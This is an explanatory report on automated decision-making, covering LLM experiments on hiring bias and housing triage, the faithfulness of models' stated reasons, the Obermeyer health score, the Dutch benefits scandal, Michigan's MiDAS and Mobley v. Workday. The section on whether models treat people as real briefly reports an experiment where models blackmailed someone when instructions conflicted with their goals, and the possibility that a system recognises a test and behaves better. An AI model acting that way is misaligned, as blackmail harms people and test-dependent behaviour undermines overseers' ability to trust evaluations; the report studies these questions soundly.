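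Disagreement with the official scores is harder to interpret, because critics say the questionnaire is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared the rankings with the services that households actually received. Among single adults, the official scores ranked a household that received intensive help above one that did not 69 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for Llama and 52 percent for DeepSeek. Among families and young people, every ranking was right between 51 and 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is vacant that week, so no ranking by need would match their decisions closely. Both models were also small for their time, so their rankings are poor evidence about the leading models of 2026.

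A separate task in the same study tested more directly whether information about consequences affects decisions. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each looked at ten pairs of households and chose one from each pair for transitional housing. The researchers varied the information they gave the models. One condition added a forecast of how likely each household was to become homeless again within two years, depending on the help it got. With these forecasts added, seven of the eight models shifted towards the priorities they showed when they saw forecasts alone. The same kind of information led most models to favour the household at lower risk, but led GPT-3.5 Turbo to favour the one at higher risk. In an earlier experiment with 458 people, forecasts had also brought out two opposed sets of priorities.

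In another condition, the models had to write their own forecast of what would happen to a family before deciding. This made no substantial difference to their choices. Perhaps they had already taken the likely outcome into account without writing it down, or perhaps their forecasts were too vague to matter. Either way, requiring an AI screener to write a paragraph about what rejection would mean for an applicant might have little effect on whom it rejects.

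### Hiring decisions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on hiring. Fourteen language models each judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. One had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Each model was instructed to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

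Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human employers at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, and ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women.

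The average gap can hide how often a name changed the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points on average, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of all pairs. That works out to about 1,460 pairs in which it favoured the White-sounding name and 2,180 in which it favoured the Black-sounding name. Two models could have the same average gap even if one changed its answer far more often. For an individual applicant, the number of changed answers matters as much as the average.

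Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal reflects how developers trained the newer models after 2023. If so, training changed the models' answers, but it is unclear what the models learned. A model that favours applicants with Black-sounding names might have learned something about past discrimination, or only that certain answers were rated more highly. One-word answers don't show which, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it.

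In their study of validity, Castleman and colleagues tested whether a screener responds to better qualifications, which should matter, while Gao and colleagues tested whether it responds to something that should not. What an applicant stands to gain or lose doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is debatable whether an employer should consider it at all.

The obvious experiment would use two versions of the invented applicant's cover letter, one saying that her savings will run out in March and the other that she has two more offers. If the model rated both versions the same, it might have overlooked the difference, or it might have noticed it and properly set it aside. To help distinguish these cases, the experiment could also ask, for example, which applicants the employer should inform first so that they can make other plans. A model that put her earlier in that order but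 left her rating unchanged would have shown that it recognised her situation and kept it out of the hiring decision. The kidney experiment similarly asked about responsibility and allocation separately.

The same kind of test would show no racial difference in the invented score model's results. The model has no field for a name or a letter, so both applicants in every pair would receive the same score. This would not mean that the model understood discrimination, or even that its decisions were fair to Black applicants as a group, since employment gaps may be more common in some groups than in others.

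### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

If a language model writes that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, the employer will probably pass that reason on. A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. A model could write a sensible reason after something else, such as the applicant's name or the order of the resumes, had in effect settled its choice.

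Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before allocating the kidney. They selected answers in which the model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose a random draw. In the large majority of these, the model first acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason to set it aside. They conclude that the random choice was deliberate. The texts do show that the models connected responsibility to the allocation. But a model with a trained habit of choosing the random option might also have a trained habit of writing about equal treatment first, so the same text could result from either habit or deliberation.

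A model's full reasoning can also be hard to obtain. *MoReBench* points out that companies with closed models tend to release only a generated summary of it. A researcher who studies such a summary may miss something that mattered, because either the summary or the reasoning itself may have left it out.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reasoning of three language models and found that the standard they used to judge their share of a treasure depended more on the question than on how the treasure was divided. Each model played one of four pirates and was asked either whether the pirate's share was acceptable or whether the pirate would like to swap with someone else. When the models could see everyone's share, they reasoned about their own gain if offered a swap, and about fair shares or envy if asked whether the share was acceptable. The exception was a division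 in which no pirate had cause for envy, where the models reasoned about envy under either question.

This doesn't prove that the reasons were unfaithful, since different questions can call for different standards, and a person might also think more selfishly when offered a swap. But it means that an employer who asked "Is this applicant good enough?" might receive different reasons from one who asked "Would you rather have someone else?" about the same applicant.

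A better way to test a stated reason is to change the detail it refers to. If a model's stated reason for rejecting the invented applicant is that she lacks recent experience, a researcher can add recent experience to the resume and see whether the decision changes. The researcher can also change details that the model did not mention. Pokharel and colleagues did something similar when they calculated which questionnaire answers best predicted each ranking of homeless households. In several rankings, blank answers were among the strongest predictors, including blank answers to questions about painkillers and head injuries. The most influential answers also differed between two runs of the same model, and a few that appeared in both runs pushed households up in one and down in the other, so a caseworker would have trouble using such answers to defend a priority list.

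Researchers could also adapt the Othello experiment to a screener by looking for an internal representation of the applicant's hardship, weakening it, and checking whether the recommendation changed. If the recommendation stayed the same however strongly the model represented her hardship, then its moving paragraph about her savings would have had nothing to do with the decision. Even a faithful reason would not answer Véliz's objection about sentience, because it would show that a consideration affected the output, not that the model understood why it mattered.

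### Whether the model treats the person as real

A language model receives an applicant's file as text, whether the applicant is real or invented by a researcher. If the model treats real and invented applicants differently, its behaviour in an experiment may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raised the possibility that a system could recognise a test of its principles and act better than usual. A model that treats a case as fiction might instead be careless about a harm that nobody will suffer.

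The experiments give models quite different signals about whether their decisions affect real people. Hosseini and colleagues had each model play a participant in a study, which makes it plain that no patient is waiting. Gao and colleagues told the models that they were screening a job application, and paired invented applicants with real job advertisements. The homeless households in the ranking task were real, but the instructions used the phrase "the following activities", which makes the task sound like an exercise. Libert and colleagues gave each model a scripted history that ended in one decision, which they acknowledge is not fully realistic.

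Small signals of this kind might matter. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues on whether models would blackmail someone when an instruction conflicted with their goals. Calling the model "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed the rate of blackmail more than removing the conflict did. This finding shows how much a detail of the set-up can affect a model's behavior, though it concerns how the researchers described the model, not whether the model thought the situation was real.

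A researcher could give a model the same application twice, described once as live and once as part of a test, and compare the recommendations. A difference would show that the description matters, but not whether the model takes an application to be live when nobody mentions a test. An employer could also run a language model alongside its recruiters for a few months without using its recommendations, giving it real applications and the exact instructions planned for actual screening. The model would receive the same input as in actual use, and researchers could add a line about hardship to copies of some applications without affecting anyone's chance of a job.

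## What the records of deployed systems show

Records of systems in use can show what an organization does with a system's recommendations and what happens to people afterwards, whereas a trial with real applications could show only what a language model recommends. These records rarely become public unless researchers get access, a government holds an inquiry or somebody sues, as an applicant did to the hiring-software company Workday. Three systems are unusually well documented. An American health-care score and a Dutch model for checking childcare benefits learned from data, while Michigan's software for finding unemployment fraud followed rules that people wrote.

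### A health-care score that predicted costs

Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. Its developers trained it on insurance records to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of scores automatically qualified for the extra help.

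Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with how ill the patients were. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

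A target variable can stand in for what matters but fail to track it for one group. Suppose a clinic spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients who live nearby, and $1,200 on patients who live far away and miss appointments. It offers a nurse to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000.

| Patient | Lives | Chronic conditions | Cost | Offered a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nearby | 4 | $8,000 | yes |
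| B | far away | 4 | $4,800 | no |
| C | far away | 6 | $7,200 | no |

Every cost prediction in the table could be exactly right, and Patient C, the sickest, would still get no nurse, while a patient who lives far away would still need seven conditions to qualify. More data on costs would not help, because the predictions would have no error to correct. The usual checks can also miss the problem. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) points out that the real score appeared well calibrated by race when judged against costs. To see the problem, one has to compare the score with something other than the costs it predicts.

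Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of scores when the target was cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The invented job applicant faces a similar problem, since her score predicts recruiters' choices, which may not reflect the ability of people who have cared for a relative. Even a model that predicted illness perfectly would not predict the consequences of a decision, such as whether a patient who was not given a nurse would end up in hospital.

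The developers knew that they were predicting cost, which was a common choice in the industry and a reasonable one in that these programmes are partly meant to save money. The study examined medical and insurance records, not the company's correspondence, so it does not establish whether anyone there had noticed the effect on Black patients before 2019. Anyone with the same records could have found it by counting chronic conditions. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the result on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. In the manufacturer's data, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent. That is a good result for a change of target, but it comes from a test and does not show how many hospitals changed what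 they did.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax administration used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. The model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, so it estimated how closely a new application resembled the incorrect ones. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In a July 2020 report, the Dutch Data Protection Authority called this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

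The model did not estimate how a check would affect a family. Officials often interpreted the law strictly, so a parent who could not prove a small part of her own payments had to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Parents lost their savings, and some lost their homes. A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticized ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration.

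The harshest part of the process therefore came from people's strict reading of a law. A high score made a check more likely, and under that reading a small mistake was ruinous. Many families also came under suspicion in other ways, such as through an investigation of their childcare agency. The model did not cause all of the harm, but it sent foreign parents for checking more often and so exposed them more often to the strict reading.

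People inside the tax administration knew about the hardship years before the government acted. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman published a critical report about the same group that August. The memo became public only in 2020. It is strong evidence that officials had received a warning about ruined families, but not that they knew how the risk model used nationality, because it concerned an investigation of a childcare agency.

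The highest Dutch administrative court abandoned the strict reading in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim. In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. A second parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in 2024.

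### Michigan's fraud rules

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the software was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and ran on "logic trees", which are fixed chains of if-then rules. The agency wrote the rules, and the company FAST Enterprises coded them.

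The rules worked as follows:

1. The software compared what a claimant had told the agency with what employers had reported.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. A claimant who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, had committed intentional fraud according to the rules. So had anyone who chose certain answers, even if she also wrote that she had made an honest mistake.
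4. The software sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had her tax refunds intercepted. The agency could also take part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, but the court found that MiDAS had no programming for determining intent. It treated an unanswered questionnaire as intent instead. This was a proxy, like predicting cost instead of illness, though no learning was involved, and it failed for people who had not seen the questionnaire. Kristen Mendyk, who sued, said that she had moved before the agency sent hers. She had reported her wages wrongly but said this was a mistake. The agency demanded $32,748, including a $22,702 penalty, and collected nearly $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds. Several later letters came back as undeliverable while the collection continued. Her case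 is less clear-cut than some because in 2017 she signed an agreement admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested in time, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had sent, found that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing, and returned the money.

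A mismatch could also come from how the agency handled earnings. Its consultants, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a period when neither she nor the employer supplied better information. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other nine weeks. Spreading the money gives her $400 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

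The error rate depends on which cases one counts. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review made public in December 2016 found errors in 93 percent of the cases the computer had decided. For a different set of about 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed about 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency later said computer errors had led to about 40,000 people being wrongly accused. Some of the errors came from a fault in importing data rather than from the rules. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of this fault, which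 meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

### Who in Michigan knew, and when

According to the court records, CSG noticed while advising the agency on fraud that staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty because they thought it too punitive. The staff evidently had some idea of the stakes for claimants, and CSG treated their reluctance as an obstacle and advised the agency to reverse this culture. But CSG also recommended that the questionnaire make the accusation clear and that an examiner review the software's recommendations. The agency adopted neither suggestion.

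Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, published by FindLaw, notes that it is unclear when he gave this advice and to which director. Another manager testified that he and Geskey had looked into an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and found none. Geskey was a defendant, so he had a reason to present himself as the one who objected.

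Sharon Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014 and received updates on the project every week or two. She said she had not been aware of any "issues" with the system, despite bad press. Another sign of trouble was the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, as FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure can't be applied to everyone accused, but it was a strong reason to review the other cases.

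Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September a federal official warned her in writing that an automated system may not make such decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. So by that autumn at the latest, the director knew both that the system found fraud too often and that the federal government considered automatic fraud decisions unlawful. It is harder to establish whether she knew before August.

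At lower levels, the agency had divided the work so that hardly anyone saw a whole case. The unit that handled claimants' bankruptcies assembled files for the attorney general without checking whether the fraud finding was valid, and its manager did not know about the automatic decisions. The head of the overpayment collection unit said she had never heard of the alleged 93 percent error rate and had no power to stop a collection. She and her staff spoke on the phone to people who owed money, but told those who questioned the decision to hang up and call another number.

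Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified. The state supreme court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier case had clearly established that notices like these were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices violated the constitution (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The agency has since replaced MiDAS's web portal with a new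 platform (CBS News, *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*).

### Errors that cannot correct themselves

In Michigan, successful appeals provided evidence of errors, but fixed rules do not change until somebody rewrites them. If a model learns from data, its developers can retrain it every year, but retraining helps only if the errors appear in the records.

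Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 85 percent. Its model estimates 95 percent for employees and 70 percent for freelancers, but in fact 92 percent of freelancers would repay. In one year, 800 employees and 200 freelancers apply. The bank lends to all the employees, and 760 of them repay, matching the model's estimate. It lends to no freelancers, so the next year's training data contain no freelancer repayment records that could correct the 70 percent estimate. The model looks accurate every year, and each year the bank turns away 184 freelancers who would have repaid.

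If the model instead predicted that 95 percent of freelancers would repay when only 70 percent would, the bank would lend to them, lose money and discover the error. But the bank has no repayment records for people it turns away, so it would not notice that it was rejecting people who would have repaid. To find such mistakes, it could lend to 50 freelancers chosen at random. About 46 would repay, and the information would cost the bank whatever it lost on the other four loans. The model by Li, Raymond and Bergman that favoured unfamiliar resumes gathered this kind of information more systematically. Even then, the bank's records would show only who repaid, not whether a freelancer who was refused a loan had to close her business.

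A related problem arises when the organization does record what happens to everyone, but its own decisions have changed the outcomes. Zhang and Coston call this decision dependency. Suppose a child-welfare hotline has received calls about 100 families with similar records. It investigated 60 of them and offered services, and 6 of these were the subject of another call within six months. It closed the other 40 cases, and 16 of those families were the subject of another call. The overall rate is 22 percent. But someone deciding whether to close a new case needs to know the risk if it is closed, which is 40 percent by these figures. A model trained on all 100 families would underestimate that risk, because its data include families who received help that the new family would not get if its case were closed.

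In symbols, let X be what the records say about a family, let T be 1 if the hotline investigates and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if there is another call. Y(0) is the outcome that the family would have without an investigation. The quantity needed is the average of Y(0) for families with record X, and under certain assumptions:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The right-hand side uses only families whose cases the hotline closed. The main assumption is that, among families with the same record, the hotline's choice of which to investigate did not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the risk. If callers had sounded more frightened in the 60 cases it investigated, the true risk of closing a case would probably be above 40 percent. The method also needs outcomes from some closed cases for every kind of family. There may be no outcomes to train on for the bank's freelancers or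 an employer's rejected applicants.

### Asking a language model to choose the target

People chose the target or the rules in all three systems. Analysts now often ask a language model to write the code for a predictive model, and the language model may then make the choice. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts accepted the outcome measure that researchers had randomly told their AI agent to favour.

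Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a task, a list of variables and ten example rows, and asked for code. The tasks concerned screening child-welfare calls, enrolling people in a health-care programme and enrolling people in job training. In each, the right target was what would happen to people without the intervention. The researchers varied the amount of guidance and collected 9,240 responses. The table shows the percentage of responses whose code estimated the right target, first with no guidance and then with a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions.

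| Task | Six earlier models, no guidance | Five newer models, no guidance | Six earlier models, with description | Five newer models, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 | 23 | 51 | 100 |
| Health care | 0 | 2 | 57 | 99 |
| Job training | 20 | 78 | 51 | 99 |

The newer models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could evidently handle the problem once someone described the situation in ordinary language. Without that description, they often mentioned the problem but left it in the code, as they did in 57 percent of their child-welfare responses. Most of those responses included a warning that the predictions did not show what would happen without an investigation. The warning would help an analyst who read it, but the code would still make families that had received help look safe.

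The request without guidance did not name the target, so a model that predicted the recorded outcome and said so did not make a mistake in the ordinary sense. But a good analyst would have asked what the predictions were for, and here the purpose was fairly easy to infer. Economists have studied the job training dataset for decades as an example of exactly this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models scored high on it because they had learned from the economists' papers.

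The method has other limits. A language model judged the responses, though it agreed with one author in 104 of 105 checks on whether newer models' code had the right target. Nobody ran the code, and two of the three datasets were synthetic. The health-care task also kept cost as the outcome, so a response could count as correct even if it repeated the error that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. The study tests whether models account for the effects of a decision, but not whether they would notice that cost is a poor measure of need.

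### Identical records from people and software

Documents about a deployed system are good evidence of its inputs. If no field carries information about an applicant's savings, even indirectly, her savings cannot have changed her score. The theorem about myopic agents shows only that a score model does not need such information, but a list of the model's fields and its training data can show that nobody supplied it. The list of fields shows much less about a language-model screener, because the model has also learned from text that the employer never saw.

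Documents can also show what an institution knew, because memos and emails have dates, senders and recipients. They are better evidence of what someone received than of what she believed after reading it. When an organization divides up the work as Michigan did, its files may together contain everything needed to recognize a harm that no single employee recognized.

None of this settles whether a system understands what it does to people. Unlike the invented score model, MiDAS contained precise information about some consequences of its decisions. It calculated each claimant's penalty and interest and tracked what she still owed. Hardly anyone would conclude that it understood debt, although it knew, in the weakest of the four senses, how much money a fraud finding would cost her.

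The court's description of MiDAS also shows why decisions alone are poor evidence of whether the decision-maker understands their effects. Agency staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees, and their findings led to the same notices and debt. An examiner presumably understood what a penalty of $22,702 does to someone who has lost her job. To work out whether a person or the software had decided Mendyk's case, the judge had to rely on the word "batch" beside each step and on the timing of the steps, which took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

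Before the agency changed its procedures, the examiners' understanding showed in the records because they were reluctant to make findings they considered too harsh. It stopped showing once the rules left them nothing to decide. The same applies to a language-model screener instructed to rate six criteria and ignore everything else. Its ratings could look the same whether or not it understood what a rejection would mean, so an employer's files would be informative only if the instructions had left it free to act on any such understanding.

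## How courts and statutes treat the knowledge of a machine

A court can often decide a case about an automated decision without determining whether the software understood anything. Some legal claims require a state of mind, such as an intention to discriminate, but others require only a harmful effect or a lack of reasonable care.

### Intent, knowledge and effects

Suppose the invented applicant sues in the United States. She argues that the penalty for employment gaps works against women, because more female than male applicants have taken time off to care for a relative. She might consider several kinds of claim.

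| Claim | What she would have to show | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment | The employer rejected her because she is a woman | An intention to discriminate |
| Aiding and abetting, under California law | The software vendor gave substantial help to an employer that was discriminating | Knowledge that the employer was breaking the law |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her loss | None, but the harm must have been foreseeable |
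| Disparate impact | A particular practice causes significantly worse results for a protected group | None |
| Liability for an agent | Someone acting for the employer broke the law in doing so | None in the employer |

Disparate impact depends mostly on how many people in each group pass. If 400 men and 400 women apply and the score model advances 160 men and 100 women, the pass rates are 40 percent for men and 25 percent for women. The women's rate is 62.5 percent of the men's, and federal guidelines treat anything below 80 percent as a rough sign of disparate impact. The employer could still win by showing that the gap penalty is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the applicant identified a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

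A manager who dislikes employing mothers might have typed in the weight of −0.05, or it might have come from old records. The pass rates would be the same either way, so the disparate-impact claim would be equally strong, but only the manager's choice would be evidence of intentional discrimination. In a negligence case, the court would ask what a reasonable person in the company's position would have foreseen and done, which resembles the "should have been aware" half of the epistemic condition.

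*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent hiring cases which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without any ruling on whether it used AI.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

The most closely watched American case about screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, rather than the employers that had rejected him. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he is an African American man over forty with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an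 hour after he applied. The court had to assume these allegations were true when it decided whether the case could go ahead.

Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. On 12 July 2024 she allowed part of the second version to proceed. Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Lin held that if employers hand over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates, the company that takes it on can be liable as their agent.

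If an employer sorted applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removed everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet program would not be the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

Workday's use of AI made no difference to this part of the ruling. Lin found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that distinguishes delegating a function to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one. In one of those cases, an appeals court held a company liable as an employer's agent after it calculated pensions from mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

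The agent in this ruling is Workday, not its program. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Lin therefore did not need to find that the software had beliefs or knew what a rejection does to an applicant.

An agent, however, normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and employers cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with Lin's ruling, which held the vendor liable partly because employers did not seem to have tight control over it. No appeals court has yet reviewed her reasoning.

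Chang would also count a vendor as an agent if recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations. A company that publishes an open language model would not count, because an employer that downloads the model has delegated nothing to the publisher. If the invented employer downloaded such a model and wrote its own screening instructions, it alone would be responsible for the results.

### Why awareness of harm was not enough

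Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Mobley had argued that the company was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but under the precedents Lin applied, a plaintiff has to show that the employer intended to discriminate. Showing that it was "merely aware" of the harm a policy would do to a group is not enough.

This part of the law therefore requires something different from the four senses of knowing the consequences. Even if a screening system forecast perfectly that its rejections would hurt Black applicants more than others, and its owners regularly read the forecast, neither fact would prove an intention to discriminate. They might be evidence of that intention, particularly if the owners had turned down an equally good system without the disparity.

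At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that, without telling employers, deliberately sells them a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not an agent, apparently nobody would be liable, which Lin called the gap that agency liability is meant to fill. Whether there is also a gap in moral responsibility is a separate question, and in her example someone at the vendor does have a guilty mind.

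The claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination also failed, because Mobley had not alleged that Workday knew any particular employer was discriminating. The disparate-impact claims survived. Lin found it plausible that something other than Mobley's qualifications explained more than 100 rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night. She also said that Mobley could ask to restore the claims of intentional discrimination if evidence exchanged in the case showed an intent to discriminate.

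### The case since 2025

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be told about the age claim and join it. Workday objected that it did not recommend applicants or screen anyone out. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that participating in a decision covers more than automatically rejecting people. The standard at that stage was lenient, and Workday could still argue later, with more evidence, that the applicants' situations were too different for a collective claim.

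Meanwhile, the federal government was retreating from claims of this kind. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. An executive order that April told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases because, as Chang points out, the text of the statute did not change.

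On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts, whose rulings do not bind her, had held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Lin also dismissed the claims under California law and one woman's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend both. The woman is a cancer survivor with asthma, and the complaint did not explain how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that screening tools would reveal either condition.

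The amended complaint alleged that the tools used data that often correlate with such conditions, including interruptions in employment and medical leave. If that is right, a screening system could disadvantage cancer survivors without containing any information about cancer. The invented score model could do the same, because an 18-month gap lowers an applicant's score by 0.90 whether she spent it caring for her father or in cancer treatment.

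On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on access to evidence of what Workday itself knew. The plaintiffs wanted the data from Workday's bias tests, but she found that attorney-client privilege protected it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and that the tests were done to provide legal advice. A public fact sheet saying that Workday tests for bias did not waive the privilege. However, Beeler ordered Workday to hand over workforce reports and federal contractor compliance documents. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so she considered these documents relevant to its "knowledge of potential demographic disparities".

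The three lawyers, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies have legal counsel direct their bias testing. This is sensible legal advice, but it may keep the best evidence of what a vendor knew about its product from the people the product rejected. The plaintiffs can still try to prove disparate impact from records of who passed and who did not, though Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data.

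On 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims go ahead, because the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California precedent a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. The amended disability claim also survived. Lin dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the procedures on its own applicants, because she had not authorized either addition. Workday told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control.

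Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a ruling, reported on 6 July, that denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age question. In September the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let them represent much larger groups of applicants. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' experts calculate that rejections of Black applicants differ from chance by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15.

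These figures depend heavily on the number of applicants. If about a fifth of applicants pass, a gap of 1 percentage point between two groups of a million people each would be 18 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap would have to be about 32 points to reach the same figure. If the experts' calculations, which no court has yet tested, are right, chance is not a credible explanation, but the standard deviations alone do not show how large the disadvantage is.

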